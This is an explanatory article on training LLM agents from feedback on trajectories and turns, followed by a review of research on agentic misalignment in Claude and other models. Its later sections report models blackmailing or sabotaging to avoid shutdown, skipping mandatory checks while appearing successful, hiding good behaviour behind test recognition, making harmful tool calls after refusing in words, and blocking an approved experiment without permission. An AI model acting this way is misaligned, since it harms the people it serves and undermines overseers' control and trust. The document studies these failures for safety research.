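# Alignment data for LLM agents: feedback on trajectories and turns

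## From judging one answer to judging a sequence of actions

Alignment data is training material that shows a language model which behaviours people want. A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and programming languages, but does not favour a helpful answer over an unhelpful one that is just as common on the web. Developers therefore train the model further on demonstrations of good behaviour and on judgments of its own outputs.

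In the best-known kind of judgment, a preference, a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Training then makes answers like the better one more likely. This method was developed for chatbots, which take in a message and write a reply. An agent built on a language model also takes actions, such as searching the web, running code, editing files or issuing payments. It reads the result of each action and acts again, sometimes a hundred times before it finishes. Each action and its result make up a turn, and the full record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory. To train an agent from judgments, someone has to decide what to judge: the final message, the state in which the agent left its environment, the whole trajectory, or individual turns. These options can give opposite verdicts on the same attempt, so the choice affects what the agent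 learns to do.

### Three stages for a single answer

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes three stages of making alignment data. It defines them for one answer to one prompt, where they are easiest to see.

Response synthesis produces a set of candidate answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for a prompt $x$. The answers may come from a stronger model or an existing dataset (the offline case), or from the policy itself (the online case). The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output. Offline answers take little compute to obtain and are often good, but the policy might almost never produce them, in which case judging them provides little information about the outputs it usually produces. Online answers fit the policy better, but they take more compute, and a weak policy produces mostly weak candidates.

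In preference evaluation, a judge assesses those candidates. The judge may be a person, an automatic test such as a check of a mathematical result, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade. LLM judges are cheap but have known biases. Song's survey cites studies in which LLM judges favoured longer answers, the answer that came first, and text from their own model family.

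Preference instantiation turns the judgments into a form an optimiser can use, which is a score for each answer, a pair with a winner and a loser, or a ranking of a group of answers.

Each stage limits the next. If all the candidates are nearly the same, even a perfect judge has no basis for preferring one. If the judge returns one verdict on the whole answer, later steps cannot identify which sentence earned it without further assumptions. Song names agents as an open problem for this scheme because existing methods supervise local outputs but do not constrain behaviour over the whole run.

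People have mostly evaluated chat models by comparing texts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, in which annotators see two completions and mark which one they prefer and how strongly, often on a five-point scale. Developers often reduce this mark to a win or loss. The preferred completion is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

Even in longer conversations, feedback usually covers only the last answer, and the earlier messages serve as part of the prompt. Lambert writes that annotators normally compare only the replies to the final prompt, and that training leaves the earlier turns out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, three to five annotators also see the conversation so far but judge only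 the last assistant turn.

### From comparisons to a training signal

To learn from such comparisons, a method needs a link between "people chose this one" and a number. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

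Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "beats", $P$ is a probability, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance. Because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The scores therefore rank the answers but don't measure whether any of them is good.

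A developer can fit a separate model to these scores, a reward model, and then use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, to push the policy towards high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They began from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against that penalty is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

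$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is that best policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy (a frozen copy of the starting model), $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What is left contains only policy probabilities, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) follows:

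$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred answer to the prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$, and $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's, and each pair changes the policy most when the rejected answer still has the higher ratio.

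DPO learns from pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, learns from a batch of attempts at one problem. The policy writes $G$ answers, a reward model or a checker scores each of them, and the method compares every score with the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

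Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer did than the average attempt. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. (Some accounts, Song's among them, leave out the standard deviation. That changes the size of the push within a group and not its direction.)

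In the basic method, every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage, $\hat{A}_i$. Suppose one of four attempts is correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of the correct answer gets +1.73 and each token of the others gets −0.58. Even a mistake that is fixed later in the correct answer gets +1.73. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a finer version, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. This version did better on two mathematics benchmarks. The problem of working out which part of an output earned the result therefore arises even without tools.

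### WebGPT: many turns, one comparison

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied these methods to an early LLM agent on a task with many turns. It gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model a text-only web browser and trained it to answer open-ended questions, nearly all from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step, the model read a written summary of the browser's state and issued one command to search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop. The summary was its only record of earlier commands. The model could take up to 100 actions before writing an answer from the passages it had quoted.

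The model learned the browser commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, and learned what makes a good answer from about 21,500 comparisons. For each comparison, a rater read two answers to the same question, each with its quoted sources. Over about ten minutes, the rater scored the sources, marked which claims they supported, and then said which answer was more useful overall. Training used only this overall choice. Raters did not judge the searches, the dead ends or the pages that the model had opened and ignored. In the RL runs, the reward model's score was likewise applied only once, at the end of the episode, along with a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model.

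The best system generated 64 answers with the model trained on demonstrations and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred those answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less. Raters preferred the RL model to the demonstration-trained one in 58 percent of comparisons, while they preferred the best of 64 answers to the demonstration-trained model's in 68 percent. One explanation Nakano and colleagues offer is that the web is unpredictable, and a system with many attempts can visit many more sites and choose among the results with hindsight.

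Judging only the final answer suited this task because a person could check it against its sources. But Nakano and colleagues recognized that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. They also noted that if the browser had allowed the model to fill in forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. They expected RL to reinforce this trick if the model stumbled on it, and a rater who sees only the answer and its quotations could not penalize it.

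### What makes a task an agent task

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, state the definition formally. At turn $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which includes databases, files and whatever a user knows but has not said. The agent does not see $s_t$. It sees an observation $o_t$, usually a piece of text that reveals part of the state. It then takes an action $a_t$, which is either text for a reader or a tool call that looks something up or changes something. The world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the cycle repeats for $T$ turns. The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process. Training tries to maximise

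$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\big]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. In many agent tasks $R$ is zero until the last turn.

Song's stages also apply to agents, but each involves more work. Response synthesis requires running the policy in an environment, and each resulting trajectory is called a rollout. Evaluation requires deciding what to judge, and instantiation requires deciding which tokens the judgment applies to. Choosing the tokens is more complicated than for a single answer because the policy generates only part of the trajectory. It produces the reasoning, tool calls and final message, while the tool results come from outside sources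 such as a database or web server. The model must read those results to act on them, but it should not learn to produce them.

Developers deal with this through a loss mask, a list with a 1 for every token that the policy generated and a 0 for every token that came from outside. Only tokens marked 1 enter the loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training models to query databases, masks the rows that a query returns, because training would otherwise reward the model for predicting those rows and so for memorising the contents of particular databases. The masked rows stay in the model's context, where later turns can use them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same rule for retrieved passages and describes a masking bug that silently ruined a run of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs.

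Masking tokens the policy didn't write doesn't correct for failures the policy didn't cause. When a server fails, the mask keeps the error message out of the loss, but training still attributes the lost reward to the tokens the policy wrote.

### What changes when the model acts

*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by independent researcher Zhang (2026), covers 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each part of a run contributed to its result. It describes six ways agent tasks differ from a single chain of reasoning, all of which affect what a judgment can mean.

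Tools and users respond unpredictably. A call may time out or hit a rate limit, a web page may have changed since the last visit, and a user may give any reply. An agent can make the same choices in two runs and get different results, so comparing the results measures luck as well as skill. Retrying from an intermediate step is also harder for an agent. A researcher can cut a mathematical solution at any line and have the model continue from there fifty times. Doing the same with an agent requires a saved copy of the environment, because feeding the transcript back to the model does not undo changes the agent made to a database.

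Much of the state is hidden from an agent, which sees the result of its database query but not the rest of the database. An action that looks foolish afterwards may have been the right one given the information the agent had. Zhang separates three situations that a fair judge would treat differently: the agent had the facts and chose badly, it lacked the facts and had no way to get them, or it was right to use a turn looking for them even though the search found nothing. Zhang notes that most current methods do not make these distinctions.

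Runs are long. The survey gives these typical figures:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on working websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
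| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one SWE-bench set-up, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Basic GRPO would give every token the policy wrote in such a run the same number. How much this hurts is less clear than the table suggests. Zhang's survey states in one place that the signal per action is roughly a hundred times worse for 100 turns than for one. Elsewhere it states that no universal multiplier for length exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline, the spread of trajectories and how the actions relate to each other. The second claim is safer. Researchers have, however, documented a failure they named the "echo trap", in which agents that learned from one reward per episode settled into repeating the same safe actions.

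An agent may also take different kinds of actions within one run, such as planning, choosing a tool, filling in the tool's parameters, writing to a user, recovering from an error and formatting a report. A single score for the run gives these actions equal weight, even though choosing the wrong tool can make the whole run fail and an untidy report hardly matters.

Intermediate steps in agent tasks are hard to check. A line of algebra either follows from the previous line or doesn't, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns, and the value of a question to the user depends on the user. Zhang concludes that checking intermediate steps is rarely possible in agent tasks. That seems a little strong, because the same survey describes a reward scheme that runs automatic checks on turns with testable results, such as executed code or database queries, and leaves the others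 to an LLM judge. Mathematical steps can also be hard to label correctly. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of judgments on such steps, are wrong.

Finally, a few turns may decide the outcome. Zhang calls them bifurcation points and describes them as rare, decisive and hard to recognise until the run is over. The evidence that they are rare is still thin and rests largely on one analysis, which used the policy's uncertainty at each action as a sign of importance. An older result from WebGPT weakly suggests the same pattern. Writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than all the browsing before it, although it took far fewer steps. Nakano and colleagues therefore added 15 answer-only episodes after each full one, which roughly doubled what the model learned from a given amount of data.

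### One refund, three judges

An invented case shows how these differences affect the labels. A shop's rules require its customer-service agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying a refund. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a 40-dollar refund.

In run A, the agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool with the right amount and writes a friendly confirmation. It never checks the customer's identity, but the customer happens to be genuine, so the money reaches the right person.

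In run B, the agent asks for the email address and postcode on the account, compares them with the record, looks up the order and calls the refund tool with the right amount, but the tool times out. The agent apologises, says it could not complete the refund and passes the case to a colleague.

| What the judge looks at | Run A | Run B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final message | Clear and friendly; the customer has the refund | Polite and honest, but no refund | A is better |
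| The outcome | Correct payment on record: 1 | No payment on record: 0 | A is better |
| Each turn | Lookup good; refund call bad, because no identity check came before it; message good | Identity check good; lookup good; refund call good; closing message honest, though a status check or a retry might have been better | B is better on the point that matters most |

The judge of the final message relies on the agent's own account of what it did. If run B had ended with a false "your refund is on its way", this judge would have had no reason to rank it below run A. The judge of the outcome would catch the false claim by checking the payment record, but that record doesn't show whether the agent skipped a check.

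Suppose GRPO uses these outcome scores, with the two runs as the group. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token the policy wrote in run A gets an advantage of +1, including the refund call that broke the rule, and every token it wrote in run B gets −1, including the identity check. Over thousands of runs, timeouts would affect careful and careless attempts equally, so that part of the error would average out. The error from ignoring the rule would remain, because an outcome reward never gives the identity check any credit. The check also adds a turn in which a customer may lose patience or mistype a postcode, so training would tend to favour skipping it.

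The judge that marks each turn identifies the turn at fault. To do so, it must know the shop's rule, notice an omission, and recognise that the agent did not cause the timeout. The training method must also be able to use marks for individual turns. If a developer averages them into one score per run, the training signal no longer shows which turn was at fault. Song describes this as a mismatch between the granularity of the judgment and that of the signal.

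Runs like A occur in practice. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls them "corrupt success": the agent reaches the correct final state while violating a mandatory constraint. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for them in τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores agents on the final state of a database and on what they finally tell the user. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet trajectories that had earned a perfect score, 48 (83 percent) contained at least one violation of procedure. However, across all 140 Claude trajectories, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade but which does not necessarily harm anyone. The 83 percent figure does not show how often more serious violations occur, such as skipping an identity check.

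*Veritas* (2026) tests the checkers themselves for the same weakness. On 33 τ²-bench tasks, the official checker rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near miss, such as a run that skipped a required step. On Terminal-Bench, whose tests inspect the computer environment an agent leaves behind, *Veritas* derived 133 altered candidates from correct final states, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. Fifteen of the 44 were equivalent to the correct state, so the tests accepted 29 of 118 real errors, about a quarter. Part of the remedy is a stricter outcome check. The evaluation method in *Beyond Task Completion* includes gates for procedural integrity, so a correct final state is no longer enough to pass. Such a gate would fail run A without anyone grading its turns.

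### How a turn reads and what it leads to

A decision to grade turns still leaves open what the grade means. A preference between single responses asks which text is better for a prompt. A grade for a turn can ask much the same thing: given everything so far, does this message or tool call look right? It can also ask what the turn leads to, that is, how well the task will go from here. That second question has no answer until somebody says who acts next. RL theory makes the dependence explicit:

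$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the continuation policy $\pi$ chooses every later action, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the whole trajectory $\tau$. The advantage of a turn is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ minus the average of $Q^{\pi}$ over the actions that $\pi$ might have taken in state $s$.

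Suppose the customer in the shop example has two recent orders and has not said which one was faulty. The agent can refund the newer order at once, which is right 60 percent of the time, or ask which order the customer means. Judged as text, the question looks less helpful, since the customer asked for money and got a question. If one customer in ten never replies, and the agent uses the replies it gets, asking succeeds 90 percent of the time and is the better turn. If the agent tends to ignore replies and refund the newer order anyway, asking succeeds only 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6) and is the worse turn. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the continuation policy.

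Researchers have built preference data on this second reading. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators answer each clarifying question according to their own interpretation of an ambiguous request. They then choose between the question and a direct answer based on whether the final output matches what they had in mind. Ties go to the direct answer so that models do not learn to ask unnecessary questions. A trained simulator can replace the users. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to any reply, scoring it by simulating the conversations that could follow. These simulated labels depend on the simulator as much as on the reply. If simulated users are more patient than real ones, the labels will overrate questions.

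Zhang defines the credit due to a turn more strictly, as the expected difference in final reward between the action taken and a stated alternative, starting from the same state and with the same later policy, time limit and checker. If any of these differ, the number measures something else. The same-state condition matters most when state is hidden, and a small example in the survey shows how badly transcripts alone can mislead. In terms of the shop, suppose the payment service runs in one of two modes, each half the time, and the agent has two refund tools. In every logged run the agent used the tool that suits the mode, and every run succeeded. These logs are equally consistent with a world where the first tool works in both modes and the second only in its own, and a world where the second works in both and the first only in its own. The first tool is better by half a success per run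 in one world and worse by the same amount in the other. It is impossible to determine which world is real from the logged text, actions and rewards, but possible by restoring a saved state and trying both tools. GiGPO and TRACE are among the methods that estimate credit for turns in practice.

Judging a turn by what it leads to is not always better than judging it on its own. In run A, skipping the identity check led to a correct payment, so an estimate of $Q^\pi$ built on the outcome reward would not penalize it. A reader who knows the rule would see the fault at once. Each method catches errors that the other misses, because a forecast of success has the same gaps as the definition of success it uses, and reading a turn on its own does not show its consequences.

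With a single response, the two questions are the same, so chat data did not need to separate them. When $T = 1$ in the objective above, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends once the model has written it. The sum reduces to one term, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, and because there are no later turns, $Q^\pi(x,y)$ is simply $r(x,y)$, the Bradley–Terry score. Zhang and colleagues describe preference tuning as this degenerate, one-step case of the agent problem. The final message, the trajectory and the turn are then the same text. The single step reflects what the data records more than what happens in the world, since people act on the answers they read and a preference label records none of what follows. For larger $T$, DPO can still compare a pair of whole trajectories, as in MOSAIC, and GRPO can compare a group of them, but neither formula shows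 which turn was responsible for the result.

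## Chat preference data in models that use tools: Anthropic's study of Claude

In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions when they worked as agents in fictional companies. What the models had learned about good answers from chat preferences had not always governed their tool calls. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause in the training data and tried several ways of changing that data. They found that the effects of Anthropic's existing chat data did not carry over to agent tasks, but that a small amount of different chat data removed most of the problem.

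### The tests and three possible causes

In these tests, a model works on its own in a fictional organisation, with tools such as email. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, gives it a strong goal. As it works, the model may learn that the organisation plans to shut it down, and it comes across an unethical way to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic calls such a set-up a honeypot and the harmful behaviour agentic misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results from three honeypots, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

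Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Alignment training might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or alignment training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the alignment data came from ordinary chats without tool use. Anthropic used this data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method described in the previous section.

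Anthropic tested this by putting a smaller, Haiku-sized model through a reduced version of its post-training that focused on alignment data, and tracking the misalignment rate during training. The rate fell slightly and levelled off early. If the alignment data had been encouraging the harmful behaviour, the rate should have risen, and if the data had covered situations like the honeypots, the rate should have kept falling. The run is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because it focused on alignment data and so shows little about the effects of the rest of training.

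Two further experiments support the idea that the model fell back on its original training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, perhaps because its good behaviour was partly tied to that character. Training on 14 million tokens of made-up stories about well-behaved AIs also significantly lowered the misalignment rate, with no change to the chat data that followed. The stories were not about blackmail or the other honeypots. This shows that adding training text can reduce the behaviour, but it does not quite prove that the original training text caused it.

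### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training the model on situations like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and the model responded to each. An LLM judge discarded the responses that took the harmful option. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining transcripts, about 10,000, reduced the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent.

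They also tried filtering the responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training, which worked even less well. They attribute this to the preference model being poorly calibrated, like Claude itself, on what good behaviour looks like in such settings. A gap in chat data can therefore weaken the preference model as well as the policy, and a developer who uses the same preference model to select agent data will reproduce the gap there.

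For the next dataset, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt when generating the model's responses. The most effective instructions were to think about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Anthropic deleted these instructions before training, so the policy learned to respond this way without them. The earlier responses had often just passed over the harmful option, while the new ones discussed the model's ethical obligations more often. The misalignment rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger dataset.

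The shorter account describes this step as rewriting the responses to include deliberation, but the longer one shows that the model generated new responses. The experiment therefore did not compare identical actions with and without reasons, and the two sets of responses may differ in other ways. The number of examples does not explain the gain, since cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. The reasons are ordinary text addressed to the user, because Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.

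In Song's scheme, the improvement came from response synthesis. Both datasets had passed the same check that the assistant avoided the harmful option, so a pass-or-fail label could not have shown which dataset was better.

In the third dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so no agent is involved. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the approval process. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the operations staff and company leaders should set it, and suggests ways to speed up approval. To build the dataset, Claude drafted questions from sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Claude then revised the questions, answered them, and rewrote each answer while referring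 to the relevant section.

| Data added to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, harmful option avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent scenarios, with reasons in the response | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in chat | 3 million | about 1% |

The last figure is inferred. Kutasov and colleagues report that leaving out the final rewriting of the answers raised the rate to 19 percent, which they describe as a nineteenfold difference. That implies a rate of about 1 percent with the rewriting, although they write in their introduction that the advice data brought the rate to zero.

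In the same comparison, chat-format advice helped very little by itself. Without the rewriting, 19 percent of runs went wrong, against 22 percent with no added data. Leaving out the revision of the questions mattered much less, as 2 percent of runs went wrong, which was within the margin of error.

The advice data also resembles the honeypots more than its format suggests. Anthropic began the pipeline with a summary of the behaviour that worried it, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Many of the resulting questions are about whether a reasonable goal justifies getting around oversight, which is the same choice an agent faces in a honeypot. Most of Anthropic's basic safety environments instead contained a harmful user request that the model could refuse, and honeypots contain no such request. So the subject of the chat data may matter more than whether it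 contains tool calls. Comparing this dataset with equally careful advice on unrelated dilemmas would test that.

Kutasov and colleagues prefer the advice data because improvement from training on it is less likely to be limited to the test. The advice-trained model did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on honeypot-like scenarios. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent, so part of its good score depended on recognising a test.

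### Tools that the task does not need

The fourth change was to reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments, usually with a short system prompt or none, in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to talk the model out of its rules. They did not change the user's message but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present, so the environments still did not involve agent work.

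Mixing these environments with the plain ones made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call this improvement substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results. The second description is safer, since they give no rates. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

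Training on documents worked better. Large collections of synthetic articles about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories about AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, models that were better aligned after training on such documents and good chat data stayed better aligned through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

### Transfer in other training runs

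An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), had found the same split between chat and agent behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and it then misbehaved in unrelated ways too. RLHF on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic ones. More varied safety training was among the remedies that worked. Both this study and *Teaching Claude Why* found limits to ordinary chat data, but in this one the harmful behaviour began with training on a capability. Kutasov's second explanation therefore describes something that can happen, even if it was not the main cause in Claude 4.

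The effects of chat training have also carried over to agents in models from other developers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two open Qwen models on single-turn chats that followed a written specification of good behaviour, then tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Chats that included the model's reasoning lowered the misalignment rate from 68 to 48 percent in one model and from 54 to 14 percent in the other. Training on documents about the specification before the chats lowered the rates to 5 and 7 percent. With enough chats that included reasoning, the second model's rate came close to zero even without the documents. Kutasov advised on this study, so it is not a fully independent check.

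Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 percent of a normal reinforcement-learning mix with conversations scored for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations that the conversations were not built for, and significantly worse on 3. One improvement was in deceptive tool use, although the added data did not reward good behaviour during tool use.

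The document approach held up less well in an outside test. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping company whose charter sometimes requires hiring a more expensive crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in new cases, one model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured saving money cut this to 13 percent. The two versions looked alike in ordinary chat evaluations, and they discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often. The models chose a crew in a single reply without tools, so what a model says about a rule can differ from what it chooses even when no tool calls are involved.

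### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Three studies from 2026 look at single decisions, in which a model can refuse in text while making a harmful tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models tools in areas such as finance and medicine, along with requests that the models should refuse. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and checked the text of the final message for a refusal. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 7.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 79.3 percent of GPT-5.2's.

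The check covered only the final message, so not all of these runs are cases of a model refusing a request and then carrying it out anyway. A model that opened a record, saw what it contained and then declined to pass it on would also count. Claude's lower figure does not show better judgment about which calls to make, because with a neutral prompt Claude used no tools in 74 percent of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

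In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models requests with the same harmful intent in separate runs, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run. The model with the highest figure, Qwen3-14B, had refused 75 percent of the harmful chat requests, so a high refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to tool use. However, the tool versions named specific tools, unlike the chat versions, which may have made a call more likely. *Mind the GAP* partly eases this concern, because naming the tools made no significant difference to forbidden calls in five of its six models.

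Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker in the tool setting than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe tool calls, but mostly because the models stopped using tools at all. When a model still made a call after this change, the call was usually unsafe.

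Neither of these studies trained a model, so they show where text refusals fail to carry over, but not whether training on refusals can help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open models one tool, which fetched a given web page. Of the calls the models made for harmful requests, 33.6 percent came with a written refusal in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which contained a tool call.

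In three models, tool calls for harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, from starting rates of 70, 85 and 90 percent, while the models still made at least 94.9 percent of the harmless calls. The other four runs were inconclusive because two models stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one made fewer harmless calls, and one produced broken output. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and the tool fetched pages, which does less damage than making payments. Still, the three successes rule out the strongest reading of the other studies, which is that refusal training in text cannot affect tool calls. A developer can also judge the calls directly, as MOSAIC does with pairs of agent trajectories.

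### Later Claude models in new situations

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. Lynch and colleagues therefore searched for new failures in simulated agent work. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has ethical objections to an experiment that its team has approved. None of the five Claude models secretly sabotaged the work, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 of 20 runs. But the Claude models blocked or altered the experiment without permission, and told the team, in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, depending on the model.

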